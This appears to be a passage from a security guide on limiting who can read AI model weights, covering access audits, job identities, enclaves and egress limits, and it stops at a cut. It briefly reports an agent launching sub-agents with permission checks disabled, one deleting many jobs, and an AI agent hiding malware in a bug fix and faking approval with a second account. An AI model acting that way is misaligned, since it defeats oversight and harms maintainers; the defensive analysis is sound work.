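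Some arrows work only under certain conditions, such as during office hours or from a particular network. *Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* (2025) therefore defines a valid access path as a chain from a user to a resource that satisfies every condition in the request. An auditor who ignores the conditions will list people who can't complete the chain.

Security specialists call the search for harmful chains attack-path analysis. Kohler, an executive at SpecterOps, which makes the widely known attack-path tool BloodHound, gives an example with four links. A build system in a development account can't administer production, but it can change a small program that runs under a more powerful role. That role can use a deployment role in another account, and the deployment role can reach production.

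SpecterOps also reports that at one client, any employee with an account in the company's login system could take over important code repositories and then use highly privileged Amazon roles. Reviewing any single system would not have revealed this, because the chain crossed three. SpecterOps sells software for finding such chains and gives few details of the case, so the case shows that such chains can exist but not how common they are.

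*TAC* (Hu and Khurshid 2023, since revised) has the best measurements of how much existing tools miss. Hu, Khurshid and their colleagues reviewed more than 14,000 operations in Amazon's cloud and identified 219 general ways for one identity to gain another's permissions. Of these, 42 involve running code as the other identity, which includes submitting a job. Their program draws a graph of the identities and passes permissions along it until nothing changes, as the auditor does with names in step 4. It also tests what an attacker could do by changing the graph with each new permission.

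They compared their program with three existing tools on 500 artificial company configurations, each containing a known route to extra permissions. The existing tools missed 12, 20 and 26 percent of the routes, and theirs missed none. In configurations from real companies, all three existing tools missed both routes, which were each at least five steps long. PMapper, the existing tool that missed the fewest routes in the artificial configurations, didn't cover running code as another identity.

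A language model wrote the artificial configurations, although the researchers checked each one by hand. Two real cases are too few to give a reliable failure rate, and the tests covered only Amazon's permissions. Still, an auditor shouldn't take a clean result from an ordinary cloud scanner as evidence that no such routes exist.

An outside auditor may also have trouble getting a company's full configuration, because companies don't like to hand it over. Hu and Khurshid's team also built a version in which the customer answers one question at a time and may decline any of them. With up to 100 questions, it missed 27 percent of the artificial routes, but it found both real ones within 60.

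Commercial tools now join more systems, but they may not cover the ones that run training jobs. Kohler lists ten Amazon services that BloodHound covered when SpecterOps announced its Amazon extension in July 2026. They include S3 and Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, but not SageMaker. Kohler also names other platforms, but not Slurm. BloodHound accepts extensions for new systems, so a company could add its own scheduler, but someone would have to work out which permissions should become arrows.

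A company doesn't need a graph product for a first audit. It can calculate the 212 in the example from two tables, one linking people to the identities they can use and the other linking identities to the copies they can read. Filling in the first table is the difficult part, especially identifying the indirect submitters.

### Testing the list with a marker file

The list is a prediction based on settings, and the auditor can test it without touching any weights. The auditor has someone put a marker file (a small file containing only a random string) beside the checkpoint, under the same access rules, and then checks which jobs can read it.

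1. Get written approval from the owners of the storage and the cluster, and tell the security team when the test will take place.
2. Ask the storage owner to create the marker with the same owner, permissions, labels and encryption key as the checkpoint. Some rules depend on a file's name or folder, so these should match the rules too.
3. Run a job under an identity that certainly has access. If it can't read the marker, something is wrong with the test.
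4. For each route on the list, ask someone who has only that route to submit an ordinary job. The job should open the marker and nothing else, and record the string, its own identity and the type of machine.
5. Ask someone who should have no access to try the same thing.
6. Delete the marker and compare the results with the list.

The company in the example has three routes through jobs, so three people could test them instead of the company running 212 tests. Two more jobs would serve as controls. One of the two people who can read the bucket directly but not through a job could open the marker from their own account.

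If a job returns the right string, the identity it ran under could also read a checkpoint with the same access rules. A refusal is weaker evidence, because the job may have run on a machine without the right storage attached or under a different identity than the auditor expected. The auditor should find the reason for a refusal before removing anyone from the list. Even a successful read shows only that a job can read a few bytes, not that anyone could get terabytes of weights out of the cluster.

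Testing indirect submitters takes more care, because the auditor shouldn't put test code in a library, image or model file that real jobs use. Even a change meant to be harmless could stop a training run that has been going for weeks. It's safer to test the route in two parts. First, an indirect submitter publishes an empty test package under the same rules as the real one. Then a separate test job loads the package and tries to read the marker. If both parts work, the auditor can count everyone with the same publishing rights.

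### Errors that make the count too low

Many undercounts come from groups. Policy Analyzer lists at most 1,000 members of a group, and Google Cloud's *Analyze allow policies* explains that the auditor needs a separate permission to see any members. The web console also stops a query after one minute and shows the results so far, with a warning that they are incomplete. Someone who copies the names into a spreadsheet may omit the warning.

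Google Cloud warns that the group "system:authenticated" on its managed Kubernetes service includes anyone signed in with a Google account, even a personal Gmail account. An administrator might assume from the name that it covers only their own company's staff. If a binding lets this group create jobs in a namespace with access to weights, the auditor can't produce a meaningful total until someone removes the binding.

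A search of Kubernetes role bindings would miss other routes. Members of the "system:masters" group bypass all role checks, so removing bindings doesn't affect them. People who can both request and approve certain login certificates can create one in another user's name. The Kubernetes documentation also warns that a new account with the same name as a deleted one inherits any permissions still attached to that name. An auditor who removes former employees from the list should check that the company has also removed their permissions.

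An auditor who queries Google's tool about a single project can also miss people, because the results leave out permissions set for the whole organisation, which apply to the project too. The tool doesn't cover Cloud Storage access control lists either, which are another way to grant access to a bucket or a single file.

### Errors that make the count too high

The most common cause of overcounting is probably the same person appearing under several names. Someone may be listed as "mchen" in Slurm, by email address in the company directory and by a nickname in the code repository. Step 5 will work only if the auditor has an identifier that all the systems share or can look up, such as an employee number. Including former employees whose accounts no longer work can also inflate the total.

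The list can also include people whose access is blocked by another rule. Policy Analyzer ignores Google's deny policies, so it can list someone whom a deny policy prevents from reading the bucket. A list based on Kubernetes roles may include people whom admission control stops from choosing the training account. The marker test can settle many of these cases. An egress limit isn't a reason to remove anyone, because it limits what people can take away but doesn't stop them from reading the checkpoint.

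Listing too many people is usually less dangerous than listing too few. Someone who loses access because of a wrong entry will complain, but nobody is likely to report a missing name. The auditor should therefore keep doubtful cases on the list and mark them as unconfirmed.

### Access that comes and goes

A correct list can go out of date within days, and some access is temporary but recurring. In *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities*, Parisel (2026) studied how the permissions of software accounts changed in a large organisation's Azure cloud. Parisel found that some accounts repeatedly returned to earlier sets of permissions, and identified persistent patterns of growing privilege that a review on a single day can't show.

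An evaluation account might gain access to a checkpoint before each model release and lose it afterwards. An audit between releases would then omit everyone who could use that account, even though they could have copied the weights a month earlier. The auditor should date each list and use the logs of permission changes to add anyone who had access at any time since the previous list.

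## Giving each job an identity that reads only what it needs

A company can let fewer people reach a checkpoint by limiting what each job identity may read or how many people can run code under that identity. Four designs do this, and a large company will probably need more than one of them.

| Design | Identity that the storage system checks | What the job can read |
|---|---|---|
| Submitter's own identity | The account of the person who submitted the job | Whatever that person may read |
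| Project service account | An account that the project's members share | Every checkpoint the project uses |
| Short-lived credentials | A temporary credential for one job | The checkpoints that the request names |
| Access broker | Any of the above, after approval | Whatever the approvers allowed, until the grant expires |

### The submitter's own identity

Slurm already works this way for files on shared storage, because a job normally runs under the submitter's UID. In August 2025, AWS announced a similar feature for its SageMaker cloud service (AWS, 2025). It lets a training job use the permissions of the person who started it, including those from their corporate groups. AWS's *Setting up trusted identity propagation with SageMaker Studio* describes how an administrator can grant named people or groups access to part of a bucket. A company could use this to let only a model's own team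 read its checkpoint folder.

Under this design, people can't use their own jobs to read a checkpoint that they couldn't read directly. The storage rules therefore give a nearly complete count of the people who can read it, and the storage logs record reads under a person's identity instead of a shared account. The count still leaves out indirect submitters, such as people who can change a library that a permitted researcher's job loads.

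The drawback is that everyone whose job needs the weights must have permission to read them directly, perhaps from a laptop. For private data, Microsoft recommends using the compute cluster's identity instead, so that data scientists need no direct access. This protects weights only if the cluster also limits what a job can send out.

Administrators have to keep every person's permissions up to date, which takes more work than maintaining a few shared accounts. The typical failure is a job that runs under a broader identity without anyone noticing. According to Microsoft, if an Azure data connection has a saved storage key, the job uses that key, whatever identity the submitter requested. If there is no saved key and the request doesn't specify an identity, the job uses the cluster's. On Amazon, if an administrator turns the feature off, new jobs run under the execution role. A company that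 adopts this design should also stop the broader identities from reading the checkpoint, so that a job that falls back to one of them fails and someone investigates.

### A service account for each project

Each project can instead have a service account that reads only that project's checkpoints, and the project's members submit jobs under that account. A credential stolen from one project then doesn't expose another project's weights. However, every member can read whatever the account can read, and the storage log records only the account, not which member submitted the job.

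This design probably takes the least work to run of the four. Someone has to create the account, review its users and close it when the project ends, but the machines renew its credentials automatically.

Project accounts tend to accumulate permissions they no longer need. Suppose a team wants to compare its model with another team's, and an administrator lets the first team's account read the other checkpoint. The comparison takes a week, but nobody removes the permission. After a few years of such requests, the account can read most of the company's models. Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy* advises that if a policy gives users more permissions than they need, the administrator should probably split the namespace into smaller ones. For the comparison, the administrator would create a temporary namespace with its own account and delete both after a week.

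### Short-lived credentials for named checkpoints

In the third design, the job's ordinary identity can't read any weights. A trusted program, the issuer, gives each job a temporary credential for the checkpoint it needs:

1. The researcher names the checkpoint in the job request.
2. When the job starts, it proves its identity to the issuer.
3. The issuer checks that this submitter may use this checkpoint.
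4. The issuer obtains a credential from the cloud provider that can read only that checkpoint, and passes it to the job.
5. The job loads the weights, and the credential expires soon afterwards.

If a job's credential is short-lived and can read only the checkpoint the job names, the job can't search the bucket for other models, and a thief who finds the credential in an old log can't use it. But a short lifetime does little to stop the submitter from copying the named checkpoint. A job that reads 10 gigabytes per second can load a terabyte in less than two minutes, and the shortest credential of this kind that Amazon issues lasts 15 minutes.

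The company has to build the issuer and keep it running, because no job can load weights while it is down. The issuer can also get access to every checkpoint it serves, so anyone who can change its code without approval can in effect read all of them. If its programmers forget the third step, the issuer becomes a confused deputy that gives any submitter any checkpoint they name.

### A broker that approves access on request

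An access broker is a service through which people request temporary permissions. A researcher states which checkpoint they need and why, the broker forwards the request to the approvers named in company policy, and the permission ends when the grant expires. The grant might give permission to the researcher's own account, or it might let them submit jobs under a project's account.

The broker revokes people's access when they no longer need it, so nobody has to remember to remove them. If the policy requires two approvers, one dishonest employee, or an attacker with one stolen account, can't obtain access alone.

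If 60 people each renew a grant every week, and two approvers each spend five minutes on every request, approvals take ten person-hours a week. Approvers with that workload may start accepting requests without reading them. Researchers may also ask for the longest grant available to avoid asking again.

A broker can also fail by controlling the wrong permission. Suppose employees need approval to read the bucket from their own accounts, but the training account has permanent permission to read it. The 180 people in the earlier example who can submit jobs under the training account can then read the bucket through a job without approval. The broker therefore has to control who may submit under each job identity as well as who may read the bucket.

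### Runs that outlast their credentials

A training run can last for weeks, but most credentials expire within hours. TU Delft, a Dutch university, has a Slurm cluster that uses Kerberos, a system in which people prove who they are with tickets that expire. Tickets there last 10 hours, and users can renew them for seven days. Slurm keeps a copy of the ticket to run the job, and users have to renew that copy while their jobs wait or run. In *Slurm and Kerberos/GSSAPI*, a thread on Slurm's mailing list, a reply from another site describes AUKS, a tool that renews users' tickets and copies them to the compute nodes. Users at that site need a ticket even to open their own login directories.

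Amazon's user sessions last longer. By default, a job can use its submitter's permissions for seven days after it starts, and an administrator can set any limit from 15 minutes to 90 days, according to AWS's *User background sessions* (2026). When the session expires, or an administrator revokes it, the job fails within 15 minutes. The user can restart it from its last checkpoint, but loses the work since then. On 1,000 processors with a checkpoint every two hours, that could waste up to 2,000 processor-hours. The limit applies to every user in the company's Identity Center, Amazon's service for managing employees' access, so an administrator who raises it to 90 days for one long run raises it for everyone.

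Temporary roles have shorter limits. AWS's *Methods to assume a role* gives a default of one hour and a maximum of 12. If a program uses one role to obtain another, which AWS calls role chaining, the new credentials last at most an hour. An issuer that runs under its own role would usually face this limit. GitLab's *Limit UploadARN session duration to 1 hour* records a fix for the same problem in the company's software for running build jobs. Jobs with a time limit over an hour failed to upload files because Amazon rejected requests for longer credentials.

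A company can avoid many of these failures by separating reading from writing. A typical training job reads a checkpoint when it starts and then only saves new ones. It can use a one-hour credential to read the starting checkpoint and a renewable credential that lets it write new files but not read existing ones. If the job crashes, the issuer checks the submitter's permission again before providing a new read credential. The issuer should also create the first read credential only when the job starts, because a job may spend days in the queue.

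| Design | What a 30-day run needs |
|---|---|
| Submitter's own identity | A session of at least 30 days, or planned restarts |
| Project service account | Nothing extra, because the machines renew its tokens |
| Short-lived credentials | A read credential at each start, and a renewable write credential |
| Access broker | A grant of at least 30 days, or a renewal before it expires |

Automatic renewal prevents failures, but it can also let access last longer than a single token. If a machine keeps renewing a Kubernetes job's one-hour token for 30 days, the job has access for all 30 days. An auditor should therefore check what stops the renewals as well as how long each token lasts.

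### Tying submitters to accounts, volumes and images

None of these designs works if submitters can choose a more powerful identity. Google's actAs and Amazon's PassRole permissions can prevent this on managed services. Kubernetes has no equivalent of its own, but a company can build one with admission control.

A rule can examine a request's contents, sender and namespace, according to Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy*. It can also check whether the sender has a particular permission. A company could create a permission to "use" the service account "trainer", give it to 12 people, and reject anyone else's job if it names "trainer". Role-based access control can limit this permission to one named account, but it can't limit the right to create jobs to those that use a particular account.

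Similar rules can cover the other parts of a request:

- **Volumes:** The rule accepts only storage claims from an approved list and rejects direct access to the machine's disk. If the shared file system trusts the UID that a pod supplies, the rule should fix that number too.
- **Images:** The rule accepts only container images from a registry that the platform team controls. It should require an image's fingerprint, because someone can later attach the same name to a different image.

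An image rule doesn't stop submitters from running their own scripts inside an approved image. Preventing that requires approval of the code itself.

If a rule checks only pods, the name on the request would be the job controller's instead of the researcher's. The company therefore needs rules for Jobs and every other type of workload that researchers may create, including types that training software adds. The rules should cover changes as well as new requests. Google has a ready-made rule that stops pods from changing their service account, and Google Cloud advises exempting the cluster's own management software from it.

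A correctly written rule can be ineffective because of how it is set up. A Kubernetes policy does nothing until an administrator creates a separate object that applies it, and that object can be set to warn the sender or record the violation without rejecting the job. An administrator can also configure Kubernetes to accept requests when the rule produces an error or its list of permitted accounts is missing. If that list is an ordinary configuration object in the researchers' own namespace, anyone with the "edit" role there can add an account to it.

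Admission control can run outside Kubernetes' main server, in a separate service called a webhook. If the webhook stops working, the cluster must either reject the requests it would have checked, which makes the cluster less available, or accept them unchecked (Kubernetes, 2023). Built-in rules, stable since Kubernetes 1.30, avoid the separate service. A mistake in a rule can still stop everyone's training jobs, so administrators should test each rule before enforcing it.

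### Stronger boundaries than rules inside a namespace

People who work in the protected account's namespace can use the account unless a rule stops them, and that rule has to cover every way of reaching it. The rule may miss a new route if someone adds a Secret containing the account's credentials or installs a new type of training job. A separate namespace provides more protection by default, because a pod can't use another namespace's service accounts, Secrets or storage claims. People also can't use the separate namespace until an administrator grants them access.

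Namespaces still share a cluster, where all pods can communicate with each other by default and some storage objects belong to the whole cluster. AWS's *Tenant Isolation* warns that ordinary namespace controls don't stop different teams' pods from running on the same machine, where a program that escapes its container might read another team's weights. Dedicated machines reduce this risk because an attacker who escapes a container reaches only the containers and volumes on that machine, although a skilled attacker might use the machine's permissions to go further.

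| Boundary | Added protection | What the teams still share |
|---|---|---|
| Separate namespace | Jobs outside can't choose its service accounts | Machines, network and cluster administrators |
| Dedicated machines | Other teams' jobs don't run beside the weights | Kubernetes' management server and its administrators |
| Separate cluster | Cluster permissions elsewhere don't apply | Possibly the cloud account and the identity system |
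| Separate cloud account or project | Cloud roles elsewhere don't apply by default | Organisation-wide administrators and permissions |

Stronger separation takes more money and management work. Google Cloud says a shared cluster needs less management and fragments resources less, and new teams don't have to wait for someone to create a cluster. AWS warns that giving every team its own machines can become complicated and too expensive. But a company protecting its most valuable weights may need only one or two strongly separated areas, and its largest training runs may already use dedicated machines.

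A new cluster also needs its own identities and storage. If it shares a Google fleet or a file system with the old one, jobs on the old cluster may still be able to read the checkpoint.

### A workable order of changes

The early steps should remove the largest groups of readers, and each one should make the next easier to test.

1. **Separate the most sensitive checkpoints.** The company moves them to a new bucket in a separate cloud account or project, and runs the jobs that need them in a separate namespace or cluster. It then deletes old copies or moves them too. If a backup stays where 300 engineers can read it, this step achieves little. Starting here means that later restrictions apply to a few jobs instead of the whole company's work.

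2. **Remove default identities.** The company stops Kubernetes' "default" accounts, the cloud provider's service agents and the machines' own roles from reading the new bucket. It also rejects jobs that don't specify an identity. If it restricted the named accounts first, people might simply leave out the account's name and use a broad default. Kubernetes recommends turning off the automatic delivery of service account tokens, but a pod's own request can turn it back on. Some pods can also get cloud credentials by another route, so the company still has to remove the default account's permission to read the bucket.

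3. **Restrict who may use each remaining identity.** The company sets role bindings, admission rules and permissions such as PassRole for each account. It can run the admission rules for two weeks in a mode that only records violations, to find legitimate jobs that the rules would have blocked. It also removes unnecessary rights to enter running jobs.

4. **Shorten credentials and add approval.** These changes disrupt work the most, and they achieve little if the earlier steps are incomplete. A one-hour credential doesn't reduce the number of readers if 180 people can get a new one whenever they want.

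After each step, an auditor should repeat the count and the marker-file test. Test jobs that could previously read the marker should now fail, while jobs that still need access should succeed.

### From 212 readers to 14

The company in the earlier example has a checkpoint that 212 people can read, most of them through the training account. It moves that account to a new namespace where only 12 people can submit jobs. The other 168 people who used the account can still train models, but under accounts that can't read this checkpoint. The company also removes the build system's permission to start jobs in the new namespace.

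The 60 people who run evaluations now send test questions to an inference service instead of loading the checkpoint. The service runs the model and returns its answers without giving them access to storage. The evaluation account loses its permission to read the bucket. The service still needs the weights, so the 12 submitters load the model into it. Only they can change the service's code or enter its pods.

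The bucket's rules still name six people. Four of them are among the 12 submitters, and the other two are not.

| Route to the checkpoint | People before | People after |
|---|---|---|
| Training account | 180 | 12 |
| Evaluation account | 60 | 0 |
| Build system's code | 25 | 0 |
| Named in the bucket's rules | 6 | 6 |
| **Total without duplicates** | **212** | **14** |

The new total is 12 + 6 − 4 = 14 readers. The company has removed 198 readers without removing anyone from the bucket's list of people. Without the evaluation change, at least 60 people could still read the checkpoint. If the build system had kept its right to start jobs, at least 25 could.

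The result depends on conditions the company needs to check. If the build system also produces the container images for the 12 submitters' jobs, the 25 people who can change its code may still be able to reach the weights. Cluster administrators and anyone who can add submitters to the namespace without approval also belong in the count. The example assumes all of them are already among the 14, but at a real company some probably wouldn't be.

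Fourteen readers is close to the "low tens" that some of RAND's experts considered necessary. If each person has a 98 percent chance of never leaking the weights, as in Nevo's illustration, the chance that nobody leaks them rises from about 1 percent to 75 percent. That still leaves a one-in-four chance of a leak, so a company would also need to restrict what the remaining readers can do.

### OpenAI's research infrastructure in 2024

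In June 2024, OpenAI described how it protected the supercomputers it used to train its models. Its research jobs ran on Kubernetes in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Role-based access control limited what people and jobs could do, and admission policies restricted containers' privileges and network access. For some higher-risk tasks, OpenAI used gVisor, which places an extra layer of software between a container and the machine's operating system.

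OpenAI used a broker called AccessManager to handle requests for permissions. More than one person had to approve access to storage that held model weights, and grants for sensitive resources expired unless someone renewed them. OpenAI could set stricter policies for some resources than for others.

Researchers may request a broad role because they can't find a narrower one that would work. OpenAI connected GPT-4 to AccessManager to suggest narrower roles for the resource a person wanted, and people reviewed the suggestions in case they were wrong.

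OpenAI also restricted who could start the systems that built and tested its infrastructure, and required more than one approval for changes to the deployed code. Automated checks enforced the expected configuration, usually several times a day, which would help catch permissions that someone had added by hand. OpenAI allowed exceptions where research required them, with other controls to compensate.

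This account shows that a leading developer considered expiring grants and multiple approvals practical for weight storage. It doesn't establish how many people could reach the weights, because OpenAI didn't publish how many could submit jobs under an identity with access to them, or whether its admission policies restricted which service accounts they could choose. A security consultancy tested the environment, but OpenAI's account doesn't include the results. In August 2026, the company reported that it had reduced standing privileges further, which suggests that some had remained despite the earlier system.

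### Whether narrow identities slow research

Researchers have good reasons to dislike these restrictions. A job might wait three days for machines and then fail because its account can't read one of the checkpoints it needs. Someone investigating an unexpected result may not know which older models they will want to compare. If the person who approves access is in another time zone, a short experiment can take an extra day.

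OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that stronger security for its research environments had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Many jobs involving its newest models were still on hold then. The delays show that a company can underestimate the work of changing a research cluster that is already in use. They came from all the changes that followed the Hugging Face incident, so they don't show how much cost or delay narrower identities alone would cause.

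Some of the delay is avoidable. The scheduler can test a job's permissions when the researcher submits it, so that a missing permission causes an error within seconds instead of after three days in the queue. A company can also approve a project's planned checkpoints together before the work begins. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Unified Studio now supports long-running sessions with corporate identities* (2025) argues that jobs that continue after their owner logs out remove the need to watch over long-running work. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, without measurements, but it does answer the complaint that a job using a person's own identity must be tied to their login session.

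A company can require approval only for the few checkpoints whose theft would do the most harm and let most researchers experiment freely with smaller or older models. In the example, people who run evaluations still get their scores, and most of the people who lose access to the training account can continue their work on other checkpoints.

The objection is harder to answer for researchers who study or modify the internals of the most capable models. An ordinary inference service isn't enough for them because it returns only the model's answers. Some could work on a smaller model, but the results might not carry over to the larger one. If the company gave 20 of these researchers access to the protected namespace, the total would rise from 14 to 34, about a sixth of the original 212. It could then judge whether the limit is too strict by measuring how long approvals take and how many jobs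 fail for lack of permission.

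## Protecting weights from people who may run jobs on them

Narrower identities cut the example company's list of readers from 212 to 14, but 12 of those 14 still submit jobs that load the checkpoint. The storage system can check which identity is opening the file but not why, because a job that loads the checkpoint to continue training sends the same request and gets the same data as a job that loads it to make a copy.

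### The limit of least privilege

Least privilege is the rule that each person and program should have only the permissions their work needs. A fine-tuning job needs to read the weights, so the rule allows it to. Once the job has loaded the weights into memory, the submitter's code can read them there. The code could save them in the job's output folder, under a name that suggests a log file, or send them to another machine. This could happen even if an auditor had found every permission correct.

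For stronger protection, a company has to control the code that runs beside the weights or the data that leaves the machines. Each of these controls hinders some research, so a company may need different ones for different groups of researchers.

### Interfaces in place of weight files

A fine-tuning interface protects weights during training the way the example company's inference service protects them during evaluation. The researcher sends training examples and a few settings, such as how many times to go through the data. The service trains the model with its own program, under its own identity, and stores the result. The researcher gets a name for the new model and can send it questions. Sending examples doesn't give the researcher indirect read access, because only the service's code runs.

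The protection fails if the interface accepts code along with the data. For example, researchers often want to supply their own function for scoring a model's answers. If the service runs that function inside its training program, the function can read the weights. The function should run in a separate container, under an identity that can't open the checkpoint, and receive only the model's answers.

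People can also use a model's output to train another model to imitate it, which is called distillation. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of that company's risk assessment, Anthropic considers a distillation attack successful if the attacker collects about 10,000 transcripts and the imitating model gets measurably better at tasks such as coding. An employee who sent an internal service one question every ten seconds would have 10,000 answers in about 28 hours. The imitation would probably be weaker than the original, but the company should still limit how much each person can use the service.

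In October 2024, Anthropic planned to give researchers "robust, user-friendly tooling without direct access to model weights" (Anthropic, 2026). Such tools suit evaluation, data generation and standard fine-tuning, but they obstruct researchers who invent training methods or change a model's architecture, because that work requires altering the code the service runs.

### A trusted loader kept apart from user code

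Some researchers need to write their own programs to experiment on a model, for example by changing its activations (the intermediate numbers it calculates) partway through an answer to see how the answer changes. A trusted loader can let them do this without giving their code the weights. The platform team controls the loader, which reads the checkpoint under its own identity and keeps the weights on its own processors. The researcher's program runs separately, under an identity with no access to the checkpoint, and sends the loader requests to run the model, return a layer's activations or alter them.

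This could suit many of the 20 researchers whom the example company might otherwise have to add to its 14 readers. But the loader and the researcher's program need to run in separate containers, preferably on separate machines. Many training programs already load weights through a shared library function, which a company might mistake for a trusted loader. That function usually passes the weights to the researcher's own program, so it doesn't protect them, even though it hides the storage credential.

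The loader also has to restrict which calculations it performs. If it multiplies any input by a layer's weights and returns the exact result, someone who sends enough inputs can work out the weights, although each multiplication looks like ordinary research. Thiergart and colleagues, in their draft standard for RAND's highest security level, call combining individually permitted operations in this way a composition attack. They found that current hardware protections for AI accelerators (the processors that run models) have no mechanism to prevent it. One approach they consider promising is to allow only larger accelerator programs that combine many steps and have been verified not to leak data, alone or together. They warn that this may be more complex to build.

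A loader still hinders research on new training methods, because that research has to change the weights with code the loader doesn't contain. It also hinders engineers who make models run faster, since much of their work is on the code inside the loader.

### Approval of job code

Once a broker approves someone's access, that person can run any code until the grant expires. If a second person must approve the code instead, the submitter can run only code that someone else has read.

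The cluster has to enforce code approvals, which admission control can do by rejecting any job whose code differs from the approved version. The comparison needs to cover the container image, scripts, settings and packages, because an approved program may load any file named in its settings. The company also has to block interactive sessions in these jobs, since they let someone run unapproved code inside a running job.

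An incident at Anthropic illustrates why the check belongs in the cluster and not in the tools people use to reach it. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, one of which deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, and has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass. The summary doesn't link the incident to any theft of weights, but an agent that skips its own checks could also submit code that nobody has read.

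If 60 researchers each submit five new versions of their code a day and each review takes ten minutes, the company needs 50 hours of reviewing every day. It can reduce this by approving a training program once and then letting researchers change only a few settings, such as the learning rate. This works for routine runs but obstructs exploratory research, in which someone may change a few lines of code and rerun a job a dozen times in an afternoon.

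Reviewers can also miss things, and an attacker can fake an approval. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran a cyber test in which some AI agents attacked real targets on the internet. One agent tried to tamper with an open-source project by proposing a code change that hid a malicious program inside a genuine bug fix, then used a second account it controlled to make the change look approved. A rule that only counts approving accounts would accept such a change. The company needs to know that the accounts belong to two different people, and can require each of them to use a hardware security key.

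### Weight enclaves in the SL5 Standard

An enclave is a separate area for the systems that handle weights, with stricter rules than the rest of the company's computers. Thiergart and colleagues put their Weight Enclaves inside a larger network that has no connection to the outside world. Any training, inference, fine-tuning or research on a model's internals that needs direct access to the most sensitive weights takes place in an enclave, where only tested and signed code runs.

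The larger network has looser rules, so that researchers can try things quickly. AI models can write and run experiments there in confined environments with few privileges, without a full human review of the code. Someone who can submit jobs on the larger network therefore can't read the weights unless they also get their code signed for an enclave or exploit a flaw in the enclave's boundary.

The draft would change who can do what in an enclave:

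- Two people must authorise operations on the weights, and at least one of them must be a custodian who has passed the highest of five levels of vetting.
- Two authorised people must be present in the physical areas that house the network, and everyone without the highest clearance needs an escort.
- Each enclave must be in a single building, and a physical limit restricts how fast data can leave it. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted storage devices.

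The third rule could prevent a company from training one model across several sites, since the sites would have to exchange large updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that some kinds of training could exchange updates once a day on physical devices. They list as open questions the security of long-distance links and whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

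These rules are meant to protect against an extreme attacker, equivalent to about 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. A task force drafted them so that AI companies could reach this level of protection by 2028 or 2029. It started with rules about buildings and hardware because those take years to prepare. Security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though the draft says this doesn't imply they endorse it.

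Anthropic (2026) reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* in May that, after early discussions, it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype isolated environments and run workloads in them to measure how much isolation reduced productivity, but had put less effort into matching physical security. It plans to run some inference systems in isolated environments soon. The public roadmap does not include a figure for the lost productivity, which would be the most useful evidence for other companies considering an enclave.

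A company can build a less extreme enclave from a separate cloud account, a separate cluster and a short list of approved programs. With either kind of enclave, researchers can no longer edit code in the same environment as the weights and see the result immediately.

### Hardware-protected computing

Confidential computing keeps data encrypted until it is inside a protected processor. The processor can produce an attestation, a signed record of the software it is running. A company can encrypt its checkpoint and release the key only to processors whose attestations show approved software. Someone who takes over the machine's operating system or copies its main memory should then find only encrypted data.

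Decrypting the weights only for an attested, approved program could prevent many cluster administrators from reading them, which permissions alone can't do. It helps much less against people who submit jobs, because the approved program still works with decrypted weights. If that program is a general training framework that runs any script, attestation will correctly identify the framework, but the script can still copy the weights. The company therefore has to approve the scripts too.

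Thiergart and colleagues found that current accelerators don't meet the requirements they set. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, protecting the accelerator's memory depends on a protected area of the machine's main processor, and commercial products generally aren't guaranteed to resist physical attacks. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, removes the need to trust the main processor and also checks the sequence of tasks the accelerator performs. New hardware features take years to develop, so the draft recommends that AI companies work with chip makers while the chips are still being designed.

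Protected processors make work harder mainly for engineers who write low-level code for accelerators. These engineers rely on tools that inspect a processor's memory while a program runs, and a protected processor may have to block them.

### Egress limits and their arithmetic

An egress limit makes copied weights slow to remove. It relies on the weights being very large compared with most other data that researchers need to take out. The time needed is:

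**t = 8 × N × b ÷ (k × r)**

Here t is the time in seconds, N is the number of weights and b is the number of bytes per weight. The thief sends data through k exits, each limited to r bits per second. The factor of 8 converts bytes to bits.

A model with one trillion weights at 2 bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second, a thief could copy it out in about 4.4 hours. At 10 megabits per second, it would take about 18.5 days.

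A thief can shorten these times in several ways:

| What the thief sends | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model, 2 bytes per weight | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |
| Whole model, compressed to half a byte per weight | 500 GB | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days |
| Compressed model through 10 exits | 500 GB | 6.7 minutes | 11 hours |
| Adapter with 1 percent as many weights, 2 bytes each | 20 GB | 2.7 minutes | 4.4 hours |

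Compressing each weight to half a byte rounds it to one of 16 values. The model loses some quality, but people often run models this way to save memory. A partial copy can be enough if the thief already has the rest. For example, someone with the original model needs only the adapter to copy a version that was fine-tuned with one. A thief can also send the model in pieces over several months.

A badly designed limit on outgoing data is most vulnerable to transfers through many exits at once. If a company caps each of its 1,000 machines at 10 megabits per second, together they can send 10 gigabits per second, and the whole uncompressed model can leave in 27 minutes. The cap has to apply to the total leaving the protected area, including backups, uploaded software packages, monitoring data and the inference service's answers.

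The delay is useful only if someone notices the transfer. Suppose the security team has a 20 percent chance of detecting it each day. The thief then has less than a 2 percent chance of staying undetected for 18.5 days, but a 36 percent chance for 4.6 days and a 90 percent chance for 11 hours. The real daily chance of detection would depend on how well the thief imitated normal traffic.

Normal traffic also determines how low the limit can be. An inference service that sends a million tokens per second, at four bytes each, uses 32 megabits per second. A limit of 10 megabits per second could work for a research area but not for that service. The company also has to send whole models to the data centres that serve its customers, so it needs an exception to the limit, which a thief might try to use.

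The limit would most affect researchers who study a model's internals. In a model with 100 layers and 16,000 activations per layer, the activations for a single token take up 3.2 megabytes at 2 bytes each. A million tokens would produce 3.2 terabytes of activations, which is more than the size of the weights. Sending that much data out at 10 megabits per second would take about 30 days, so these researchers would have to do their analysis inside the protected area and take out only the results.

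### Anthropic's measures since 2025

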